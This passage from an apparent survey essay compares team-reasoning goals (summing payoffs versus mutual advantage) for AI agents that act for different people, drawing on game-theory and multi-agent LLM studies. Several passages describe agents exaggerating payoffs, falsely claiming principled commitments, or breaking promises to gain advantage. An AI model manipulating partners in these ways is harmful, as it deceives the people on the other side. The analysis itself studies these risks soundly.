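Suppose each player in the coordination game adds payoffs with probability *s* and otherwise seeks mutual advantage, and each plays the option her own goal favours. If *s* is between 11/23 and 0.6, the other player is likely enough to choose A that a summing player has no reason to switch by herself, and likely enough to choose B that a mutual-advantage player has no reason to either, but the two players' choices match only about half the time.

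Circumspect reasoning improves on this because a team can change the plan for both of its possible members at once. If the summing team keeps playing A while the other team plays B, its expected total is 12*s*² + 11(1 − *s*)². If it switches to B, the total is always 11, so playing A is better only if *s* is above 22/23, or about 96%. If the mutual-advantage team keeps playing B while the summing team plays A, its expected mutual advantage is 40%*s*² + 60%(1 − *s*)². If it switches to A, the mutual advantage is always 40%, so playing B is better only if *s* is below 1/5. Since *s* cannot be both above 22/23 and below 1/5, at least one team would always do better by switching.

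The theory doesn't establish which team that is. For any *s* between 1/5 and 22/23, neither team would want to depart from a plan in which everybody plays A, or from one in which everybody plays B. Pacuit and Roy show that this kind of model is equivalent to a game in which each team is a single player. Each team wants to match the other, but they prefer different matches, which is the same kind of problem that team reasoning was supposed to solve for individuals.

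### When each side adapts to the other

Adapting to the other player's goal may not help if both players do it. Suppose Row adds payoffs, Column seeks mutual advantage, and each knows the other's goal. Row expects Column to play B and so plays B, while Column expects Row to play A and so plays A. They have swapped choices and still get nothing. If each foresees that the other will adapt, both return to their original choices and again fail to match. They match only if one of them carries this reasoning an odd number of steps further than the other.

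*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) studies the general problem for partners who have not worked together before. A rational person will intend to coordinate only if she believes that the others intend to, which depends on what they believe about her, and so on without end. The paper gives an exact algorithm for computing this infinite hierarchy of beliefs when there are finitely many possible states of the world. But the players still need initial probabilities for each other's behaviour, and someone with an unfamiliar partner may have no good basis for choosing them.

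Adaptation makes things worse in a different way in the sacrifice game. If Row wants to maximize the total and expects Column to cooperate, Row defects, because this raises the total from 4 to 5. A Column who seeks mutual advantage and expects this will defect to protect herself. But if Row expects Column to defect, Row cooperates, because the total is then 3 instead of 2. If Column expects that, she cooperates too, and the cycle starts again, so no pair of definite choices is stable. The only stable pattern is for each to cooperate half the time, which gives Row an average of 2 and Column 1.5. Joint cooperation would give Row the same and Column more, so the total would also be higher.

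One way out is to accept a rule that nobody thinks is best. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) considers people who try to act as they would want everyone to act. If their rule allows many efficient outcomes, they have to bargain over which to choose, and they go back to acting individually if they can't agree. The paper suggests that they may prefer a coarser rule that avoids this risk, even if the finer one could lead to a fairer distribution. It calls this an institutional trap, but accepting it can be sensible. In the coordination game, the wrong match reduces total payoff by 1 unit or mutual advantage by 20 percentage points, while a mismatch leaves the players with nothing.

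### Repetition, signals and conventions

If the players meet repeatedly, they soon notice a mismatch in the coordination game and can correct it. They can also compromise by playing A two times in five and B otherwise. Row then averages 7.6 and Column 3.8, each 76% of that player's possible gain. Under both definitions, this is better than always playing B. For the summing agent, the average total of 11.4 is only 0.6 less than the total from always playing A.

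The sacrifice game is harder to learn from. Row can watch Column cooperate many times without discovering whether she accepts the loss, and Column cannot tell a summing Row from a selfish one. Exchanging roles would help, because a summing player would cooperate in Column's position and a selfish player would not. If both kept to the summing plan while alternating roles, each would average 2.5, more than the 2 each would get from constant cooperation. Without evidence from exchanging roles, Column may mistake a summing Row for a selfish one. Karpus and Radzvilas suggest that someone who starts by reasoning as a team member may quickly return to best-response reasoning after meeting a defector, so a difference in team goals could end cooperation between two people who both wanted it.

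A signal can work faster, provided both players understand it the same way. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022) shows that if people may interpret a message differently, each can believe it without being sure that the other does. In the coordination game, "I will play A" is a much better message than "Let's do what is best for both of us", which one player may take to mean A and the other B.

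Even a clear message may get lost. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) uses a game in which two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart and should meet in the canteen only if both arrive before 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both are early enough. But her colleague may have arrived at 8:50, and would then have to consider that she might have arrived at 9:00. Arriving earlier only lengthens this chain of reasoning, so it never becomes common knowledge that both are early enough. The sender of a message that might not arrive is in a similar position. But the players can meet the thresholds in the coordination game without common knowledge. If the message gets through 95% of the time and the partner acts on it whenever it does, *p* is at least 0.95, well above both thresholds.

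Promises are less reliable in the sacrifice game than in the coordination game. A player who announces A in the coordination game has no reason to play anything else if her partner believes her. In the sacrifice game, a Row who maximizes the total payoff can raise it by promising to cooperate and then breaking her word once Column believes her, so Column can rely on her promise only if she also cares about keeping it. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that AI coding agents failed to keep commitments and that communication alone did not improve their coordination. In Sugden's theory, nobody has to cooperate without assurance, and Gold notes that public acts of commitment or repeated experience of how people behave could provide it.

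Players who share a known convention don't need to send a message. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), which studies two agents that can help each other along their routes through a network, proposes either a fixed rule, such as maximizing the total gain or the smaller of the two gains, or a shared random signal that determines what each agent does. Either would work in the coordination game. But if several rules or signals are available, the players have to coordinate on which to use, and Karpus and Radzvilas point out that the choice may depend on their cultural background and the norms of their society.

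An agent who follows Sugden's theory can play their part in whichever match is the practice. In the sacrifice game, a convention that Row defects and Column cooperates would make behaviour just as predictable, but the theory would give Column no reason to cooperate, because she would get less than her maximin payoff.

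## Which definition an AI agent should adopt

Developers influence an AI agent's team goal through its training and instructions, so they can choose that goal before the agent meets any partner. They often choose it without discussion, through the training reward.

### Training with a shared reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. The simplest way to make several agents cooperate is to give them all the same reward, such as the number of parcels that a group of warehouse robots delivers. That reward is the function *U* in Gold and Sugden's premises. As in Hi-Lo, the best outcome for one agent is the best for all. A shared reward makes sense when one company owns all the robots and only wants the parcels delivered.

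If the agents act for different people, a shared reward has to combine those people's payoffs, usually by adding or averaging them. The units developers use to record the payoffs then determine how much each person's payoff counts relative to the others', even if nobody intended that. Training on a shared reward also doesn't prepare an agent for a partner with a different goal.

In *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities*, Zhang (2026) studies teams that face an adversary and points out that earlier work on these games gave all team members identical payoffs. In Zhang's main example, the adversary has one option that is always better for it, which leaves the two team members playing Chicken. If both give way, each gets 6. If only one presses on, she gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both press on, each gets 0.

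Suppose a planner replaces each member's payoff with the team's average. Giving way is then better whether the other member gives way (6 against 4.5) or presses on (4.5 against 0), so the planner tells both to give way. But the members still have their original payoffs, and each can get 7 instead of 6 by pressing on while the other gives way. If both try this, they collide and the total is 0.

Zhang's remedy is a mediator who privately tells each member what to do. Half the time the mediator tells both to give way. Otherwise it tells one to give way and the other to press on, and each member is equally likely to be the one told to press on. A member told to give way knows that the other is also giving way with probability 2/3, so she expects 14/3 whether she obeys or not. The expected total is ½ × 12 + ½ × 9 = 21/2. Zhang calls the drop from 21/2 to 0 the price of ignoring the differences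 between members, and proves that it has no upper limit across games.

The total is 12 if both members follow the plan and give way, which is more than the mediator achieves. It falls to 9 if one member abandons the plan, and to 0 only if both do. Giving way also has the highest mutual advantage, at 86%, so maximizing either the sum or mutual advantage leads to the same plan in this game. The loss comes from expecting members to carry out a plan that each would rather break. Team reasoners would carry it out, but an agent trained by somebody else might not.

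### When developers choose different goals

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) asks what happens when separately trained agents have different standards of fairness. In its hypothetical example, two companies each train a system to negotiate on their behalf. Each company expresses its standard as a welfare function, which serves the same purpose as a team payoff. In the paper's simplest game, a match on B gives payoffs of (4, 1), a match on S gives (2, 2), and a mismatch gives nothing. B has the higher total, 5 to 4, while S has the higher minimum payoff, 2 to 1, so the two standards lead to different choices.

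Stastny and colleagues trained agents to play this game repeatedly, as well as a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. For comparison, they used the Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin game with only one cooperative outcome. One training method explicitly maximized a welfare function and punished defectors. The other had no explicit welfare function, but taught each agent to account for how its partner was learning.

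They then paired agents that had not trained together. When there was only one cooperative outcome, the agents usually cooperated. In the two games with several, performance fell slightly when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. In the coin game, some agents also mistook a partner's attempt at a fair outcome for defection and punished it.

The experiment shows that agents can each be cooperative by their own standard and still fail together. But it compares the sum with a welfare function that penalizes inequality, so it doesn't quite test the sum against mutual advantage. Each match in the simple game gives one player all of her possible gain and the other player half of hers, so Karpus and Radzvilas's measure of mutual advantage is 50% for both matches. A shared coin toss between the matches would have a mutual advantage of 75%, and Stastny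 and colleagues note that it also maximizes Nash's product.

Later work discusses the problem for language models. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) introduces a variant of the board game Diplomacy and proves that a simplified board has two efficient equilibria that differ in which player gets a contested province. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that AI negotiators without shared norms will be prone to this kind of failure, and suggests they could make values-based commitments to each other.

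*GTAlign* (2025) instead sets the goal in training. It scores the welfare of the user and the assistant, and trains the assistant to maximize the square root of the product of the two scores. This ranks outcomes the same way as Nash's product when both players' gains are measured from 0. A high score for one side therefore cannot make up for a score of 0 for the other, but this training cannot help an agent whose partner has learned to maximize the sum of the payoffs.

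### What language models do

Most tests of language models cannot show which team goal a model has. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), for example, uses a game whose two matches have payoffs of (10, 7) and (7, 10). Both matches have a total payoff of 17 and a mutual advantage of 70%, so each definition ranks them equally.

The same limitation applies to a much larger test in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), in which 41 openly available models played six games. In one game, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and gets twice the lowest effort in the group, minus her own effort. If everyone chooses 10, each player gets 10, which is the best result under either goal.

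Kumar and colleagues then put the same models into teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget. Models that chose higher effort in the game wrote more accurate reports, even when the analysis controlled for general ability. So the games measure something useful about a model's willingness to cooperate. But since all players have the same payoff function, the results provide little evidence of how a model would divide unequal gains.

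Unequal results are also easy to misread. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that in symmetric games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a model get different payoffs only if one cooperates and the other defects. A measure of inequality in these games therefore only counts one-sided defections. Similar total gains could also hide differences in behavior, such as those in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), where people made concessions out of fairness while language models accepted most offers.

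Chicken should be more informative, because the goals can conflict there. In *GT-HarmBench*, both models gave way in 77% of Chicken scenarios. This is consistent with a preference for equal benefit, but also with cautious selfishness, because giving way avoids the worst outcome. In simple coordination games, models mostly picked whichever option the prompt listed first.

Coordination with unequal payoffs seems to be harder than cooperation, at least for older models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models such as GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as people in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma but did worse than people in coordination games. Prompting models to think about their partner before choosing improved coordination. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), the larger of two models did better at dividing objects without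 communicating, but giving the models more time to reason did not help.

A model's choices may also reflect an aversion to inequality itself. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that Gemma, an open model from Google, places a value of about −0.54 on each unit by which it is ahead of its partner. In the unequal coordination game, a match on A yields payoffs of (10, 2) and a match on B yields (6, 5). A Row player with this weight would value A at about 5.7 and B at about 5.5, so she would be nearly indifferent even though A gives her 4 more. If she chose B, an observer could easily attribute to her a team goal she doesn't have.

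Telling a model which goal to pursue also does not guarantee that it will pursue that goal well. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), agents negotiated over allocations after receiving different ethical frameworks. An agent scored 5.17 on the utilitarian metric when given a utilitarian framework, but 5.54 when given one that prioritizes the worse off. Developers therefore need to test how an agent behaves rather than rely on its instructions alone.

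*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) sets efficiency against equality, but the model allocates resources to a group it doesn't belong to, so it doesn't have to coordinate with a partner. A better test would give models the three-option matching game proposed earlier for people. It should pair models from different developers, because two copies of one model may match just because they share habits.

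### People with AI partners

An agent's partner may also be a person, and people may treat an AI agent differently from how they treat another person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments on this with participants in the United States. In its Trust game, the first player can stop or send. Stopping gives each player 30 points. If the first player sends, the second can return, which gives each player 70, or keep, which gives the second player 100 and the first 0. The points were worth money to the participants, and the AI agents copied the choices that people had made in the same role.

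*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how many people cooperated.

| Decision | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
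| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | – | – |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | – | – |

The Americans took advantage of AI partners more often than human ones, even though they thought the AI at least as likely to cooperate. Among second players in the Trust game, 83% expected an AI partner to send and 79% expected a human to. In the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperative partner, the difference between how they treated AI and human partners was small and not statistically significant, which suggests that they were not simply trying to beat the AI.

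In Japan the gap between human and AI partners was not statistically significant either. The samples were too small to rule out a modest gap, but it was significantly smaller than the gap in the United States. People in Japan who had exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it than their counterparts in the United States (2.5 compared with 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6).

Karpus and colleagues connect the American results to theories of mutual benefit, including those of Sugden and of Karpus and Radzvilas. People may cooperate because they see their partner giving something up too, and they may not think a programmed agent gives anything up. This would fit Sugden's requirement that each player have reason to believe the others reason as she does.

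A simpler explanation is that the AI has no use for money. Returning loses the second player 30 points and gives the AI 70, so a second player who adds payoffs should return only if a point for the AI counts for more than 3/7 as much as a point for her. If nobody benefits from the AI's points, keeping gives the higher total. Under Karpus and Radzvilas's measure, a partner with nothing at stake cannot belong to the team. In a replication, participants who were told that the AI earned money for an institution still exploited it, but a loss to an institution may not feel the same as a loss to a person. An agent that acts for somebody should probably make clear who that is.

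The first player earns more on average by sending than by stopping only if the second player returns more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. At the rate Americans return to AI partners, an agent that sends can expect 23.8 points, compared with 30 for stopping. At the Japanese rate it can expect 39.2. An agent that maximizes the total would send in both countries, even if it were certain to get nothing back, because the total is at least 100 after sending and only 60 after stopping.

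*The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas* (Shen, Karpus and colleagues, 2025) studied a different situation, in which two people played each other but only one could consult a chatbot. Access to the chatbot made no statistically significant difference to cooperation among the 484 participants. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, 28% of assisted players cooperated, compared with 48% of unassisted players in the same role. With about 50 players in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

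The chatbot did make people expect less cooperation. In the Trust game, 82% of second players predicted that an unassisted first player would cooperate, but only 53% predicted this of a first player who had the chatbot. A partner may therefore suspect an AI agent's user of selfishness even if the agent has a cooperative goal.

### Adding payoffs by default

The four policies below are for an agent that acts for a user and doesn't know its partner's team goal. No published experiment compares them. The calculations and the arguments about manipulation apply the published definitions to new cases, and come from the literature only where a source is named.

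The first policy is to maximize the total payoff, and the best argument for it is that an agent will meet many partners in many roles. If every agent follows this policy and each user is equally likely to be in either role, each user expects half the total, so the highest total gives every user the highest expected payoff. In the sacrifice game, where Row gets 5 and Column gets 0 if only Row defects, each user would average 2.5 over time, compared with 2 if both agents always cooperated.

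This argument fails if users don't play each role about equally often. A user who is always Column gets 0 every time, though she could guarantee herself 1. The policy therefore suits agents that belong to the same company, or users who have agreed to accept losses in some games in exchange for gains in others. Otherwise, an agent that takes the 5 for its user imposes a loss on someone who never agreed to it.

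Adding payoffs also requires them to be comparable, and a partner can change the team's choice by exaggerating hers. In the unequal coordination game, suppose Column multiplies all her reported payoffs by 1.4. The total is then 12.8 for A and 13 for B, so the team switches to B, which Column prefers. In the sacrifice game, once she multiplies them by more than 2, the highest reported total comes from Row cooperating while Column defects, so Column gets 3 and Row gets 0.

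Row's agent cannot easily tell this exaggeration from an honest report that the outcome matters a great deal to Column. If both sides exaggerate, the total becomes meaningless. Measuring payoffs in a common unit such as money makes lying harder, but only if a pound matters about equally to both users.

### Mutual advantage by default

An agent that maximizes mutual advantage is immune to this trick, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs doesn't change her share of her possible gain. The policy also requires that each player expect at least her maximin payoff, so it needs much less consent from a partner than maximizing the sum does. An agent that randomizes, though, should apply this condition to every possible outcome, not only to the average. Both properties are good reasons to maximize mutual advantage between strangers whose payoffs nobody can compare.

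The main objection is that people can sometimes compare different parties' gains. Suppose a hospital and a shop share a delivery van. One route gets urgent medicine to the hospital on time but gives the shop only 30% of its possible gain. The other gives the shop all of its possible gain and the hospital 40%. The measure selects the second route, although almost anybody would choose the first. An agent that ignored the stakes would be following a formula when its user, and probably the shopkeeper, would not want it to.

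A player can also manipulate mutual advantage with other kinds of false report. In the unequal coordination game, the team chooses B because its mutual advantage is 60%, against 40% for A. Suppose Row, who prefers A, falsely claims that she would still get 4 from a mismatch. Her reference point rises to 4, so B appears to give her only (6 − 4)/(10 − 4), or 33%, of her possible gain. A still has a mutual advantage of 40%, so the team switches to it.

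Row can also exaggerate her best outcome. Suppose Column could give her a gift that would reduce Column's own payoff by 20. Nobody expects the gift, but if Row claims it would be worth 20 to her, B gives her only 30% of her supposed best payoff, and the team again switches to A. Ignoring outcomes that best-response reasoning excludes would prevent this, but it would also rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

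A false claim about one's fallback is perhaps easier to expose than a false claim about one's stakes. If Row says that another supplier has offered her the same goods, Column's agent can ask to see the offer, but it can do little to check how much Row would like a gift.

### Matching the partner's goal

The third policy is to work out the partner's goal and adopt it. This is appealing because in the coordination game either match is far better than none. Stastny and colleagues tested a version of this policy with agents that each had a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When an agent noticed that its partner was following a different welfare function, it drew again from its own set, and it punished only real defection. This improved cooperation considerably, and coordination failed only when the two agents' sets did not overlap.

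But an agent first has to recognize the goal. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents can complete tasks while respecting local norms. For norms about allocation, Claude Opus 5 completed the task and followed the norm in 24% to 30% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36% to 49%, compared with 67% for people. A language model with prior knowledge of the norms did both in 85% to 88%, so the main difficulty seems to be finding out what the norm is.

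*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Language models coordinated better with people when their prompts stated human social norms explicitly, and agents trained to imitate records of human behaviour did not match the models given these prompts. Where possible, it is better to tell an agent its partner's standard than to make it guess.

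A flexible agent can also be exploited. Stastny and colleagues point out that an agent willing to follow either of two welfare functions will always end up with the one its partner insists on. In the coordination game, Row does best by claiming to care only about the total, and Column does best by claiming to care only about mutual advantage. Neither has to lie about the payoffs to do this. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists as an open problem how to protect against agents that falsely claim principled commitments.

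The damage is limited in the coordination game, because a Row who gives in still gets 6. In the sacrifice game, a selfish Row could claim to be maximizing the total, and a Column who matched that goal would accept 0. Even if the claim were true, Column's user would not have agreed to the loss. An agent should therefore match its partner's goal only within limits that its own user has set.

### Adding payoffs above a baseline

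The fourth policy discards every profile that doesn't leave each player above her baseline, and then picks the highest total among the rest. If the baseline is the maximin payoff *m*ᵢ, the agent looks for the profile *s* that

maximizes *u*₁(*s*) + *u*₂(*s*), subject to *u*ᵢ(*s*) > *m*ᵢ for both players.

In the sacrifice game, only joint cooperation gives both players more than 1, so the agent cooperates. In the unequal coordination game, both matches give each player more than the baseline, and the agent chooses A. The rule requires payoffs above the baseline because in Karpus and Radzvilas's version of Chicken, a player who gives way while the other presses on gets exactly her maximin payoff. A rule that required only "at least" the baseline would allow that outcome and select it for its higher total.

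The best argument for this policy is that it limits what a player can achieve with a false report. If Column multiplies her payoffs, her baseline rises in proportion, so the same profiles pass. She can still change how the players share the gains from cooperation, for example by moving the team from A to B in the coordination game, but she can no longer impose a loss on Row by getting him to accept 0 in the sacrifice game.

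A player can also lie about her baseline. If Column claims that she could get 3 without Row, A no longer passes and the agent chooses B. The lie carries some risk, because if Row also claims a baseline of 7, B fails too and they have nothing left to agree on. Exaggerating carries no such risk when the agent considers only the sum.

Zhang's solution has a similar form, since it maximizes the total among arrangements that no member wants to leave. But it requires that members would keep to the plan, not that they benefit from it. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, only joint defection meets that requirement, whereas the baseline allows joint cooperation. An agent that relies on the baseline therefore needs some assurance that its partner will do her part. Given the return rates in the Trust game, it should send money to the average Japanese participant but not to the average American one.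 Asking each person for a commitment would be fairer than judging her by her country.

A fixed limit also has a practical advantage, because a rule that deletes certain profiles before the agent chooses is easier to check than a goal the agent has learned. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) argues that a separate mechanism should enforce fairness norms while a negotiating system runs, because training alone cannot reliably make the system respect them. "Cannot" seems too strong, since the paper also cites an experiment in which better training restored nearly symmetric outcomes.

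The policy has two weaknesses. It still needs an exchange rate to choose among the profiles that pass, and it allows a profile in which one party barely benefits. If one match has payoffs of (10, 0.1) and another has (5, 5), the policy selects the first, because its total is 10.1 instead of 10. Developers could require a larger minimum gain, or use mutual advantage for the second step whenever payoffs are not comparable. In the hospital's case they are comparable enough, and an agent using the sum would send the van by the first route as long as the shop gained something.

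With those changes, mutual advantage seems the best default for agents that act for different people. Users who are willing to accept losses, as a parent might be for a child, can say so, and the agent can drop the baseline for them. Users who meet repeatedly can apply the definition to the whole series of games. In the sacrifice game, they could swap roles each time, with only Row defecting. Both would then end up above the baseline on average, as long as neither quits after her own turn to gain.

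The hardest part is choosing the baseline. Using the maximin payoff as the baseline rewards threats, as in the robbery. Counting only what people may rightfully do avoids this, but somebody then has to decide what those rights are before the agents meet, and a table of payoffs does not contain that information.
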